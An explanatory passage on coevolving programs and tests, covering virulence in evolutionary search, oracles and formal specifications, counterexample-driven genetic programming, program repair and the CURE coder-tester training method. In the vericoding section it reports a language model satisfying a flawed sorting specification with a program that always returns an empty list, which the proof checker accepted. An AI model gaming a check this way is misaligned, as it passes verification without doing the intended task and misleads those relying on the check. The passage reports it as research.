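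This matters more for sorting than for counting, because a network that sorts only 95% of its inputs is incorrect. Suppose that late in a search only a few tests still find a fault, and each defeats one network. For these tests x is 1, and for the rest it is 0. At λ = 0.75, their fitness values are 0.89 and 0, so the useful tests are still favoured for reproduction. At λ = 0.5, both values are 0, so the search no longer favours the only tests that expose the remaining faults.

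A good setting for λ would therefore change during a run, with low virulence when the tests are far ahead and high virulence when the two sides are evenly matched. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing*, wrote in 2003 that they had not yet found a way to do this automatically. The thesis then proposed estimating engagement from the number of different scores in a population:

engagement = (different scores present − 1) / (different scores possible − 1)

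A parasite that plays five contests, with half a point for a draw, has 11 possible scores. If 8 of them occur in a population of 20, engagement is (8 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.7. One of Cartlidge's rules sets the virulence λ to this value, but never below 0.5. A fully disengaged population has only one score, so its engagement is 0 and its virulence is 0.5.

In *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization*, Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud (2011) used machine learning to adjust virulence continuously. They report that their method found the most productive settings in a simple game. On sorting networks and maze navigation, it was more efficient than both fixed reduced virulence and a method that archives earlier opponents. Adapting virulence removes the main weakness of the original proposal, the need to guess one setting for the whole run.

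### Why more variety isn't enough

Evolutionary searches already have methods for keeping a population varied, and these might seem to solve the same problem. In one of them, resource sharing, each opponent is worth one point, split among all the individuals that beat it, so an individual scores more for beating an opponent that few others can beat.

Cartlidge and Bullock compared resource sharing with reduced virulence in a matching game between 50 hosts and 50 parasites, each a string of 100 bits. In each contest, the host must match either the parasite's 1s or its 0s. The more 1s the parasite has, the more likely the 1s are to count. If it has 60, the probability is about 95%. The host wins if it matches at least 30 of the positions that count.

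With maximum virulence and no sharing, the hosts kept switching between mostly 1s and mostly 0s, and the populations sometimes disengaged. Sharing stopped the switching but split the hosts into two groups of specialists, one for 1s and one for 0s. Together the groups won about half their contests, but each host was still helpless when the other digit counted. With λ = 0.5 and no sharing, the hosts became generalists that could match some parasites on either digit. With sharing and λ = 0.5 combined, the hosts first split into specialists and later became generalists. These results again come from typical single runs, not averages.

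Cartlidge and Bullock conclude that the two methods serve different purposes and can be used together. A population may contain many kinds of host and still be disengaged if every kind loses to every parasite.

### The same stall in language-model training

Coder-tester training can stall in a similar way, because GRPO provides no learning signal on a task when all the programs sampled for it get the same reward, whether they all pass or all fail.

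When a task is very hard or very easy for the model, all the programs in a group often get the same reward. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, and each of eight programs independently earns a 1 with probability p. The probability that all eight get the same reward is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is less than 1% for p = 0.5 but about 66% for p = 0.05 or p = 0.95. Larger groups reduce this probability. With 64 programs, the group size in DeepSeekMath, it falls to about 4% for p = 0.05, but it is still about 53% for p = 0.01.

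The effect of a test that is too easy or too hard depends on how the reward combines the test results. If the reward is the number of tests passed, a test that every program passes or every program fails has no effect once GRPO subtracts the mean. It only wastes computation, unless all the tests are like that and there is no signal left. But if a program earns 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, a single test that no program passes gives them all a reward of 0, so the other tests provide no signal either.

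Of the three programs for finding the largest element of a list, only the correct one, A, passes all the fair tests t1, t2 and t3, so its advantage is +1.41, while B and C each get −0.71. Adding t4, which wrongly expects 2 as the largest element of `[2, 9]`, reduces all three rewards, and therefore all three advantages, to 0.

The tester can stall for the same reason. If all the tests it writes for a task earn equal rewards, none of them becomes more likely.

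An equal-reward group resembles a disengaged population in that the scores don't separate better solutions from worse ones. In evolution, mutation keeps changing the solutions, so they get worse, but in GRPO a zero advantage adds no random change to the weights, so the model keeps what it has learned. Its performance on the stalled task can still change, because updates from other tasks alter the same weights. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model can also pull the weights back towards that model, which is a little like the hosts falling back to 50% 1s.

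Recovery can be easier too. The model samples new programs each time it meets the task, so with p = 0.05 and groups of eight, about one group in three will have mixed rewards even if the weights don't change. But if the model has almost no chance of writing a correct program, more sampling won't help, and either the task needs easier tests or the model has to improve through other tasks.

### A moderate test can still be wrong

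Adjusting test difficulty restores differences between scores, but it doesn't check whether the tests are right. Such a check matters a great deal when tests carry their own expected outputs, which can be wrong. The experiments on sorting and counting didn't need one, because the correct result of every contest was known.

We can see this by applying Cartlidge's formula, with λ = 0.5, to the five tests in the table of list programs:

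| | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of test | fair | fair | fair | wrong output | forbidden input |
| Defeats among A, B and C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Fitness | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Defeats among B and C only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fitness | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With all three programs present, t4 falls from first place to last, but only because every program fails it. The formula scores t5 as highly as the two good tests, even though t5 uses an empty list, which the task forbids.

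The same rule is harmful before the correct program A has appeared. The fair test t3 scores zero, the same as t4, because B and C both fail it. The test t5 shares first place with t2. But t3, which requires the largest element of `[-2, -7]`, is the only fair test in the set that exposes C's bug. If t3 disappears from the population, C passes every fair test that remains.

No value of λ can separate t3 from t4 here, since both defeat the same two programs. That takes an oracle.

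## Who decides the right answer when the solutions are programs?

The right output for a new input was easy to compute for Hillis's sorting networks, but it rarely is when the solutions are general programs. The search therefore needs another oracle, meaning another way to determine the right output.

An oracle doesn't need to produce the right output if it can check whether a given output is right. *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques* (Arcuri, 2009) gives the example of a sorting program that receives 4, 3, 2, 1 and returns 1, 4, 2, 3. A checker can reject this output because 4 comes before 2, even if the checker cannot sort.

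### What can serve as an oracle?

| Oracle | What it costs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal specification, checked on each output | Someone has to write the requirements in logic | It may omit or misstate a requirement, and it judges only the inputs that the search tries |
| Automatic prover | The same specification, plus computing time for each program | It inherits the specification's errors, handles only some kinds of program and may give no verdict |
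| Reference program | Little if one exists, otherwise someone must solve the task first | It passes on its own bugs and may reject other acceptable outputs |
| Fixed tests written by people | Someone has to work out every expected output | They cover few inputs, and some expected outputs may be wrong |
| A person judging each output | Too much time for more than a few outputs | People make mistakes |
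| Agreement among several programs | Only computing time | It confirms any error that most of the programs share |

People disagree about how hard it is to write a specification. Arcuri and Yao (2007), in *Coevolving Programs and Unit Tests from their Specification*, thought it was usually easier than writing the program. Two years later, Arcuri conceded that it might be harder, and suggested this as one reason why industry rarely uses formal specifications.

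A reference program is most useful when the new program should behave exactly like an old one. If the goal is to make existing software faster, for example, the old version can supply the right output for as many inputs as the search needs. A new task usually has no existing program that can supply the right outputs.

Arcuri points out that with fixed tests, the search can still evolve which tests to run in each generation. It can't add new tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* relies on fixed tests.

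Agreement among the programs is the easiest way to decide the right answer, but it works only when most of them are right. Arcuri let groups of ten evolved programs vote on each output. All 100 groups he tried gave only correct answers on a task where 91% of the programs were correct, but none did on a task where 15% were. He suspected that the wrong programs shared faults.

### Evolving programs from a specification

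Arcuri and Yao used a formal specification to judge programs and evolved unit tests to make those programs fail. They tried this on four problems in 2007. *Co-evolutionary automatic programming for software development* (Arcuri and Yao, 2014) extended the method to seven problems, which Arcuri's thesis covers in detail.

Each specification has a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. For a program that finds the largest element of a list, the precondition is that the list is not empty. The postcondition is that the result is in the list, no element is larger, and the program leaves the list unchanged.

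A test in this system is only an input. The search runs a program on it and measures how far the output is from meeting the postcondition. The distance is zero if the output is right. If the postcondition requires a ≥ b but a is smaller, the distance is b − a plus a constant K. The search adds the distances when several conditions must all hold, and takes the smallest when any one of them is enough.

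Program B from the earlier table, which returns the last element, gives 1 for `[3, 1]`. That is 2 less than the 3 in the list, so the distance is 2 + K. Program C, which starts its maximum at 0, gives 0 for `[-2, -7]`. This is larger than both elements but equal to neither, and the nearer one is 2 away, so the distance is again 2 + K. A wrong answer that is nearly right scores better than one that is far off, so selection can rank programs that pass the same number of tests.

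The scores of the two sides are:

program's score = size/(size + 1) + errors/(errors + 1) + sum of its distances over all tests

test's score = sum of the distances of all programs on that test

Programs with low scores and tests with high scores breed. Size is the number of elements in the program's code, and errors are forbidden operations such as dividing by zero.

These rules remove both unfair tests from the earlier table. Test t4 had the wrong expected output for `[2, 9]`, but here tests don't contain expected outputs. Test t5 used an empty list, which violates the precondition. The distance for such an input is zero whatever the program does, so t5 would score nothing.

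Arcuri evolved 5,000 programs for 200 generations against 60 tests and an archive of 40 more. Olsson had found that tests easily get ahead of sorting networks, but Arcuri worried that his early tests would be too weak to expose faults. So every fifth generation, he evolved the tests for another 1,024 generations against only the best program. That takes about 61,000 program runs, compared with at least 300,000 for an ordinary generation.

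He also tried dividing the tests into groups, one for each way of violating the specification. For a sorting program, one group checks for outputs that are out of order and another for outputs that aren't a rearrangement of the input. In this version, a test that every program passes still earns something for coming close to a failure, so selection among the tests can continue when the usual scoring would give them all zero and let them drift.

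### What the specification could and couldn't do

Arcuri ran each method 100 times per task. In the table below, the first number in each cell is how many runs produced a correct program. The second is how many produced a wrong program that passed all the tests in the final generation. To decide which programs were correct, Arcuri ran them on 10,000 tests designed for the task and read the code of those that passed.

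| Task | Random tests | Evolving tests | Evolving tests in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest element | 8 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 15 / 0 |
| Check whether all elements are equal | 0 / 34 | 3 / 78 | 3 / 71 |
| Classify a triangle | 0 / 0 | 0 / 72 | 13 / 36 |
| Swap two elements | 0 / 85 | 12 / 1 | 18 / 0 |
| Put two elements in order, with swapping built in | 0 / 94 | 18 / 66 | 91 / 7 |
| Sort a list, with ordering of two elements built in | 97 / 2 | 97 / 1 | 86 / 6 |
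| Find the median, with sorting built in | 99 / 0 | 96 / 4 | 99 / 1 |

For the last three tasks, the search could use a ready-made program as a building block. Without one, no run of any method solved them.

The triangle results show that a reliable oracle isn't enough to ensure correct programs. With ungrouped evolving tests, 72 runs ended with a program that passed every current test but was wrong, and no run produced a correct one. Grouping the tests helped, but only 13 of the 49 programs that passed were correct. Checking outputs against the specification gave the right verdicts, but the tests didn't include the inputs on which the incorrect programs fail.

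Arcuri illustrates how easily this can happen with a program that simply returns a + b − c for a triangle with sides a, b and c. The right answer is 0 for an impossible triangle, 1 for one with three different sides, 2 for one with two equal sides and 3 for one with three. The program gets all four of these right:

- (5, −2, 3) gives 0
- (4, 3, 6) gives 1
- (9, 9, 16) gives 2
- (3, 3, 3) gives 3

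But it gives 5 for (5, 5, 5).

A specification can also guide the search poorly. A sorting program's output must be in order and must be a rearrangement of the input. An empty program always outputs a rearrangement because it leaves the list unchanged, and a program that writes the same number everywhere always outputs an ordered list. Combining the two programs yields nothing useful. Arcuri found that most runs on sorting quickly settled on one of them. He suggested treating each requirement as a separate goal, so that a program making some progress on both could survive.

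The comparison with random tests is less favourable to coevolution than it looks. Ungrouped evolving tests did significantly better than random ones on only two tasks, swapping and ordering two elements. Both tasks need two positions in a list of at most 16 elements, but Arcuri drew random positions from −128 to 127. At most one random test in 256 would have two valid positions, so at least two thirds of the random sets of 100 would contain no valid test. A program that did nothing would pass such a set, which probably explains why wrong programs passed the final random tests in 85 and 94 runs. With evolving tests, selection could keep and copy a valid test once one appeared. Drawing only valid positions for the random tests might have removed much of the difference.

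This objection doesn't apply to the triangle task, which has no precondition. Grouped tests produced 13 correct programs on that task and random tests produced none, which is better evidence that evolving the tests can help. But grouped tests did significantly worse than random ones on sorting.

### Replacing the test population with a solver

A program that passes every evolved test may still fail on an input that the search never tried. Krawiec, Błądek and Swan (2017), in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, dealt with this by using an automatic solver to look for failures. Their method works as follows:

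1. Run every program on the tests collected so far and count how many it passes. At the start there are no tests, so all programs score zero.
2. Give programs to the solver together with the specification. One version of the method does this only for programs that pass all the tests, and another does it for every program.
3. The solver looks for an allowed input on which the program violates the postcondition. If it proves that there is none, the program is correct and the search stops.
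4. If the solver finds such an input, called a counterexample, add it to the tests and breed the next generation.

Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, x and y, but a program returns x whenever y ≥ x and y otherwise, which gives the smaller number. The solver finds the counterexample x = −1, y = 0, where the program returns −1 instead of 0.

The solver treats the code and the specification as logical formulas and works out, without running the program, whether any allowed input could violate the postcondition. If it determines that none can, it has proved that the program meets its specification for every allowed input, even if there are infinitely many. Arcuri and Yao's method can't provide such a proof.

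A counterexample is only an input, and adding an expected output can make the test unfair. If the specification requires any positive number, for example, a test with an expected output of 1 would fail a correct program that returns 2. In the longer journal version of 2018, *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, Błądek, Krawiec and Swan therefore use the solver to find an acceptable output and then look for a different one. The first becomes the expected output only if there is no second. Otherwise the test has no expected output, and the solver has to check each program on it, which takes much longer. If the solver can't find any acceptable output, the specification is contradictory and the search stops.

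The 2017 experiments used 12 small tasks, such as finding the largest of four integers or counting the positive ones. Krawiec and colleagues compared counterexamples with randomly generated tests. In both cases the solver decided when a program was correct. Under the best selection method and with equal numbers of program evaluations, the search solved the same ten tasks in all 30 runs with either kind of test. But finding a program that recognises whether three numbers form an arithmetic series took 38 seconds on average with counterexamples and about 18 hours with random tests.

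When every run on a task had the same time limit, of 30 minutes or less, runs with counterexamples still solved ten of the 12 tasks every time and never solved the other two. Runs with random tests and the same selection method succeeded about 40% of the time across the 12 tasks. The random runs also used twice as many programs, so the tests weren't the only difference, but this is good evidence that targeted tests save time. It isn't evidence for evolving tests, because here the solver finds each new test directly and the tests accumulate without evolving.

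The 2018 version covered 24 tasks, including text tasks such as extracting the first name from a full name. Success rates were highest when the solver checked programs that passed at least 75% of the tests. Checking only programs that passed every test left the search with too few tests, while checking every program probably added many tests that exposed the same fault. Błądek and colleagues left out the comparison with random tests for the text tasks because a random string would almost never satisfy the precondition, as with the random positions in Arcuri's swapping task.

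These proofs are possible because the programs are simple. The arithmetic programs take a fixed number of integers and use addition, subtraction, comparisons and if-then-else choices. They have no loops and can't multiply two inputs. Arcuri's programs had loops and worked on lists of varying length, so the success rates of the two methods aren't comparable. Even on programs simple enough for a solver to handle, it can run out of time or memory before reaching an answer.

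Evolution wasn't needed for the arithmetic tasks. Two existing tools that construct programs directly from specifications solved them all, usually in under a second, though their programs were often much longer than the evolved ones. Evolution was more useful on the text tasks. The one direct tool that could handle them solved 2 of 13, while the evolutionary versions averaged success rates between 54% and 82%.

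*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) applies the same kind of check to language models. One part of the system proposes specifications and another writes programs to meet them. Verus, a verifier for part of the Rust language, accepts a program only if it meets its specification. These specifications are practice problems, so an odd one can still be useful for training. But someone who wants a particular program has to make sure the specification describes it.

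### Repairing programs without a formal specification

Most real software has no formal specification, but it often has tests and bug reports from users. Automated program repair searches for a patch, a change to the code that removes a bug. Repair tools usually judge a patch by running the project's own tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. A patch may pass every test and still leave the bug in place, a problem known as test overfitting.

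*Evolutionary Testing for Program Repair* (Ruan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by evolving patches and tests together. Its tool, EvoRepair, evolves patches until it has 20 that pass all the current tests, then evolves new tests to make those patches fail. Patches that fail can still supply material for new ones. The tool needs an oracle for the new tests, so Ruan and colleagues wrote checks by hand from the bug reports. They added each check to the program and prevented patches from changing or removing it.

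They illustrate the method with a simplified version of a real bug in a function that takes two inputs, p and d, and returns d/(d − 2). The function divides by zero when d is 2 and returns a negative number when d is 1. The check taken from the bug report requires a result between 0 and the largest number the program can store. The project's only failing test uses p = 0.49 and d = 2.

One patch does the calculation only if p is above 0.5 and otherwise returns 0. It passes the test but still divides by zero for larger values of p, as a new test with p = 0.6 and d = 2 shows. Two other patches pass both tests. One changes the formula to d/(d − 1), and the other returns 1 when d is exactly 2. Both fail a further test with d = 1. The surviving patch uses the original formula when d is above 2 and returns 1 otherwise.

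Ruan and colleagues started with 59 Java bugs that an earlier repair tool, ARJA, could patch well enough to pass the existing tests. They could write checks for 39 of them. For another 14, the bug report didn't describe the expected behaviour clearly enough, and the remaining 6 had no bug report.

EvoRepair ran ten times on each of the 39 bugs and generated about 14,500 patches that passed the tests available at the time, but 69% of these patches later failed new tests. At least a third of the patches from each of the other repair tools also failed the new tests. This strongly suggests that passing a project's own tests is often poor evidence that a patch is correct.

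The evidence that EvoRepair repairs more bugs is much weaker. It found a patch that passed all its tests for 33 bugs in at least one run, but a correct patch for only 8, compared with 7 for ARJA. EvoRepair was also the only tool with access to the checks from the bug reports, and it wasn't compared with a version that used the same checks without evolving the tests. Its practical advantage is that a developer has far fewer patches to read, since it keeps at most 20 per bug, while ARJA produced over 200 on average.

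The checks are also limited. For 20 of the 39 bugs, they only detect whether the error named in the report happens again. In the example with d/(d − 2), a patch that always returned 1 would pass the check for every input, even though it discards the formula. No evolved test could defeat that patch, but a developer's test that expected 2 for d = 4 would.

### Does a specification settle the matter?

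With a formal specification and a prover, tests only guide the search, and the final program comes with a proof. The proof shows only that the program meets the specification, which may differ from what its writer intended.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives an example in which the task is to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification requires the output to be in order. It also requires that a number appears in the output if and only if it appears in the input and occurs exactly once in the output. A language model found that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies both requirements. An empty list counts as being in order, and because it contains no numbers, both sides of the "if and only if" are always false. The proof checker accepted the program.

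Coevolving tests can't correct this mistake, because the empty list satisfies the specification for every input and so this program passes every test. Checking whether each input has only one acceptable output, as Błądek and colleagues do, would at least give a warning, since the specification accepts both the empty list and the intended `[3, 5]` for the input `[5, 3, 5]`. But some tasks have several right answers, so a person would still have to decide whether the warning mattered.

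Specifications can also contain mistakes that let unfair tests back in. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for code with proofs, includes several faulty specifications written by language models. In one, the precondition allows every input, although the task has clear restrictions. With a precondition like that, the empty list in t5 would count as a fair test. In another, the postcondition mishandles n = 0, so it rejects a right output and accepts a wrong one. The benchmark detects these mistakes by trying the specifications on test cases whose right verdicts are already known, so checking a specification also requires an oracle.

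*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes this as a general limit of verification, which is good at showing that a program meets its specification but helps little in judging whether the specification is right. A specification still has a practical advantage over a large set of tests, because a person can review it once, and correcting a mistake in it corrects the judgment of every test that depends on it.

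That advantage shrinks if a language model writes the specification after seeing the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a description of the task and code that might be wrong. Wrong code could pass verification because the model's specification was too weak or repeated the code's mistake. More elaborate prompting didn't fully prevent this.

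## Can a test writer learn from a programmer's mistakes?

A formal specification makes it possible to check a program on any input, but most programming tasks come with only a description and a few tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Yinjie Wang, Ling Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, a method that uses those few tests to decide which programs count as correct and trains a language model to write more tests. The tester learns from the coder's failed attempts, because a test gets the highest reward when the wrong programs fail it and the correct ones pass.

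### Where the right answers come from

One model acts as both programmer and test writer. For each task, it writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The training system runs every program on all the new tests and on the trusted tests, which came with the task and are never changed by training.

A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes. CURE treats a program as correct if it passes all of them and wrong if it doesn't. The reward for a new test depends on which of the correct and wrong programs pass it. CURE then adjusts the model's weights with a GRPO-style update, first for writing programs and then for writing tests.

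The paper and the abstract of its conference version, *CURE*, both say that CURE works without "any ground-truth code". This means that nobody has to supply a correct program for each task, which earlier methods needed in order to check the expected outputs of new tests. CURE still needs ground truth, because the right answers in the trusted tests are its only source of information during training about which programs are correct.

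The new tests don't affect the coder's reward. In Hillis's experiment each side's score depended on the other, but here only the tester's score does. The coder is scored against a fixed standard, so a wrong program can't earn reward by passing a new test whose expected output is wrong. Such a test can affect the coder only indirectly, through the weights that the two roles share.

The tester never sees the programs either. Its prompt contains the task description and advice to choose an input whose output it can work out reliably. The reward is its only information about the coder's mistakes, so it has to learn from that which kinds of input tend to expose faults.

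### When does the program with the most passes win?

After training, the model can use its tests to choose among its own programs. For a new task, it writes 16 programs and 16 tests, then submits the program that passes the most tests. It has no trusted tests at this point, so wrong tests can change which program it submits.

*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which the task is to add two numbers. Three of the five tests are right and two are wrong. Two correct programs each pass the three right tests. A wrong program passes two of the right tests and both wrong ones, so it outscores each correct program by 4 passes to 3.

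Wang and colleagues worked out when this can happen. They compare one correct program with one wrong program, using three probabilities:

- p_u is the chance that a test is right.
- p01 is the chance that the wrong program passes a right test.
- p00 is the chance that the wrong program passes a wrong test.

The correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. It therefore gains a point on its rival when a right test catches the wrong program, which has probability p_u(1 − p01). It loses a point when the wrong program passes a wrong test, which has probability (1 − p_u)p00. On any other test the two programs tie. The correct program's average lead per test is

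μ = p_u(1 − p01) − (1 − p_u)p00

In the addition example, p_u is 3/5, p01 is 2/3 and p00 is 1, so μ is −0.2. Over five tests, this adds up to −1, which is the one-point defeat.

The theorem says that as the number of tests grows, the probability that the correct program wins approaches 1 if and only if μ is above 0. If μ is negative, that probability approaches 0, so extra tests make the choice worse. When μ is positive, the chance that the correct program wins with m tests is at least

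1 − e^(−μ²m/8)

Suppose 60% of tests are right and the wrong program passes 40% of the right ones, so p_u = 0.6 and p01 = 0.4. The table shows what happens as p00 rises. The last column gives the probability calculated directly instead of from the bound.

| p00 | μ | Tests needed for 95%, by the bound | Chance that the correct program wins with 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 185 | 99.9% |
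| 0.2 | 0.28 | 306 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 0 | no number is enough | 44% |

The bound requires far more tests than necessary. If p00 is 0, for instance, the wrong program can never outscore a correct one, so a single test that catches it is enough, and seven tests give a 95% chance of including one. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter form of the same inequality, with 2 in place of 8, which reduces the required numbers of tests from 185 and 306 to 47 and 77.

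These figures are for one correct program against one wrong one. A model choosing among 16 programs may have to avoid 15 wrong ones, and the chance that at least one of them beats the correct one can be up to 15 times as large.

Yes-or-no tasks are harder, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. With only two possible answers, a program that is wrong on an input gives the same answer as a wrong test for that input. If the program is wrong on a share e of inputs, and the tester's errors are unrelated to the program's, then p01 is 1 − e and p00 is e. The formula simplifies to μ = e(2p_u − 1), which is positive only if more than half of the tests are right. With many possible answers, a much less accurate tester can still be useful, because a wrong program rarely gives the same wrong answer as the test.

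### When the coder and tester make the same mistake

Chen and colleagues use the same probabilities and state the assumptions behind them. Two of these are that programs and tests are independent samples, and that whether a program passes a test depends only on whether each is correct. The second assumption ignores which mistakes they contain, but a wrong program is much more likely to pass a wrong test that contains the same mistake.

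Suppose the task is to return the largest element of a list. A tester that makes a slip might write t4, `[2, 9]` → 2, which programs A, B and C all fail. A tester that misreads the task as asking for the element furthest from zero might write `[-7, 3]` → -7. The correct program and most wrong programs fail this test too, but a program based on the same misreading passes it.

If 40% of the tests contain that misreading and the rest are right, a program that shares it has a p00 of 1. With p01 still at 0.4, μ is −0.04, and with enough tests the wrong program almost always scores higher than a correct one. Writing more tests doesn't help, because the same model keeps making the same mistake. A positive μ averaged over many tasks can hide a negative μ on the tasks that the model misreads.

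*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes the same point about software agents that test their own code. Code and tests based on the same interpretation of a task fail on the same inputs. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the interpretation from the first agent's code or notes. Even then, two copies of the same model share their training data, so some of their errors may still be correlated.

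There is good evidence that a tester catches fewer faults after being shown a faulty program. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five models and kept those that passed at least half of their benchmark's tests. The models caught about 25% of the faults when they wrote tests from the task description alone, but about 14% when they wrote them after the faulty program in the same conversation.

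The number of tests and the share of code they ran didn't explain the difference. Tests written from the description were often less likely to include an input that made the faulty program fail. They still caught more faults, which suggests that their expected outputs were more often correct. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't measure this directly, but the result supports CURE's decision to hide the programs from the tester.

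Hiding the code can't remove a misreading that the model would make anyway. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), most of the failed programs had passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden ones, which could be due to shared misunderstandings or weak tests. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found correlated failures among programs from all the models it tested, though less so among the stronger ones. If different models tend to fail together, using another model's tests may not solve the problem.

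*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) compared tests written by the same model that wrote the code with tests written by other models. The code had to be repaired after a software library changed. A model that misread the notes on the change tended to write tests that matched its misreading. Yet tests from the same model let through 16.1% of the wrong repairs on average, compared with 18.7% for tests from other models. The study found no sign that models are especially bad at catching their own errors, and suggests that the tester's ability matters more than its independence.

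CURE's figures also suggest that shared mistakes were not dominant on its benchmarks. Before training, only 27.8% of the tests that the 14-billion-parameter model wrote for LiveBench, a set of coding tasks, were right. At that accuracy and with p01 at 0.4, μ is positive only if p00 is below 0.23. Choosing programs by how many tests they passed still raised the share of tasks solved from 36.4% to 51.7%. Most of the wrong tests must have done little harm, probably because, like t4, they failed right and wrong programs alike.

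### What the tester earns

CURE's reward for the tester is an estimate of how much each test adds to μ. Wang and colleagues describe it in words as two cases:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

The table applies this to the five tests for the largest-element task, where program A is correct and programs B and C are wrong. In the first row of rewards, a test earns one point for every program that fails it, as in the simplest arms race.

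| | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of test | fair but trivial | fair | fair | wrong output | forbidden input |
| One point per failure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| CURE's reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| CURE's reward without program A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| CURE's reward if C passes the trusted tests | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward works well when A is present. The best test, t3, now earns the most, and the tester loses a point for the forbidden input in t5 because C passes that test and A doesn't. GRPO gives the five tests advantages of about −0.39, +0.59, +1.57, −0.39 and −1.37. Under the simplest rule, t4 had the highest advantage.

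But t4 still gets the same reward as the trivial test t1, because neither changes which program wins, so neither affects μ. Someone who wanted to reuse the tests later would strongly prefer t1.

A larger problem arises if none of the sampled programs is correct. The condition that every correct program passes then holds automatically, since there are none to fail. Read literally, the rule gives t4 the same reward as t3, and t5, which uses a forbidden input, the same reward as the fair test t2. This is the same confusion between out-of-reach and unfair tests that affected the evolutionary searches, and it would be common on hard tasks. If the coder solves a task 5% of the time, 44% of its groups of 16 programs contain no correct one. Skipping those tasks when training the tester would avoid the problem, but the paper's appendix doesn't specify whether CURE does this.

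The printed formula also probably contains a notation error. It gives the bonus for a good test only if a product over all 16 programs is 1, but a single wrong program makes that product 0, and if there are no wrong programs, there is no bonus to give. No test could therefore earn a positive reward, and the advantages for t1 to t5 would be the same as if A were missing. The product was probably meant to cover only the correct programs, since one of the paper's comparison experiments trains on samples with positive rewards, which no test would have under the printed formula.

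The last row of the table shows a limit that remains even when the formula is right. Suppose the trusted tests include no list of negative numbers, so C passes them all and CURE counts it as correct. The fair test t3 exposes C's bug, but CURE now scores t3 as a test that rejects a correct program, and its reward drops from 2 to 0. The tester is rewarded only for separating programs that the trusted tests already separate, so it gets nothing for finding a fault they missed, though it may still learn general habits that expose such faults.

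The tester also needs the coder to keep making mistakes, since every test earns 0 when all 16 programs are correct.

### What the training achieved

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 4,500 competition problems. They measured the share of generated tests that were right, the share of tasks solved with one program, and the share solved by choosing the program with the most passes out of 16. The table averages their results over five benchmarks.

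| Model | Right tests, before → after | One program, before → after | Best of 16, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 27.3% → 60.0% | 30.2% → 34.5% | 36.5% → 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 40.2% → 82.9% | 35.8% → 42.1% | 45.2% → 53.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 52.4% → 78.5% | 63.4% → 64.9% | 69.0% → 70.8% |

Averaged over the two Qwen2.5 models, test accuracy rose by 37.8 percentage points, the success rate with one program by 5.3 and the success rate with the best of 16 programs by 9.0. Qwen3-4B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, trained for only 50 steps, compared with 350 for the Qwen2.5 models.

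The better tests account for less of the 9.0-point gain than their accuracy suggests. About 5.3 points came from writing better programs, which leaves about 3.7 for better selection. For Qwen3-4B, test accuracy rose by 26 points, but the advantage of choosing among 16 programs over writing one grew by only 0.3. This fits the theorem, because replacing a test like t4 with one like t1 raises accuracy but doesn't help to separate right programs from wrong ones.

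Better tests also can't help when none of the 16 programs is correct, or when correct and incorrect programs behave alike on all the tests. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measured the second problem with another small model and up to 500 programs per task. Even with the best possible use of the test results, accuracy was 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points below the share of tasks with at least one correct program.

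The gain in writing single programs is not clear evidence for coevolution, because the coder's reward came only from the trusted tests, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues compared CURE with training only the coder, for 100 steps on the 14-billion-parameter model. With only the coder trained, the tests didn't become more accurate and the model was worse at choosing among programs, so training the tester helped at least with selection. The best-of-16 results come from a single run on each benchmark, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

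Another comparison replaced CURE's tester reward with a reward of 1 if every correct program passed the test and 0 otherwise, which rewards trivial tests as much as discriminating ones. After 100 steps, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the incorrect ones. With CURE's reward, which favors tests that expose wrong programs, the figures were 36.5% and 9.1%. The tests were better, but wrong programs still passed more than a third of the correct ones.

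If both versions had written correct tests 73.3% of the time, which is the fully trained model's accuracy on LiveBench, μ would have been 0.38 with the simple reward and 0.44 with CURE's, a moderate gain.

Two example tests in the paper show how a correct test can miss a fault. The task is to cut a list into three consecutive parts so that the sum of their first elements is as small as possible. The trained model wrote `[2, 3, 4, 1]` → 6 and `[4, 1, 5, 2, 6]` → 7. Both outputs are correct, but a program that adds the three smallest numbers passes both tests. That program is wrong because the first part has to start with the list's first element. On `[12, 1, 2, 3]`, it returns 6 when the correct answer is 15. The model finds outputs by working through a small example, which helps it get them right but limits which faults it can expose.

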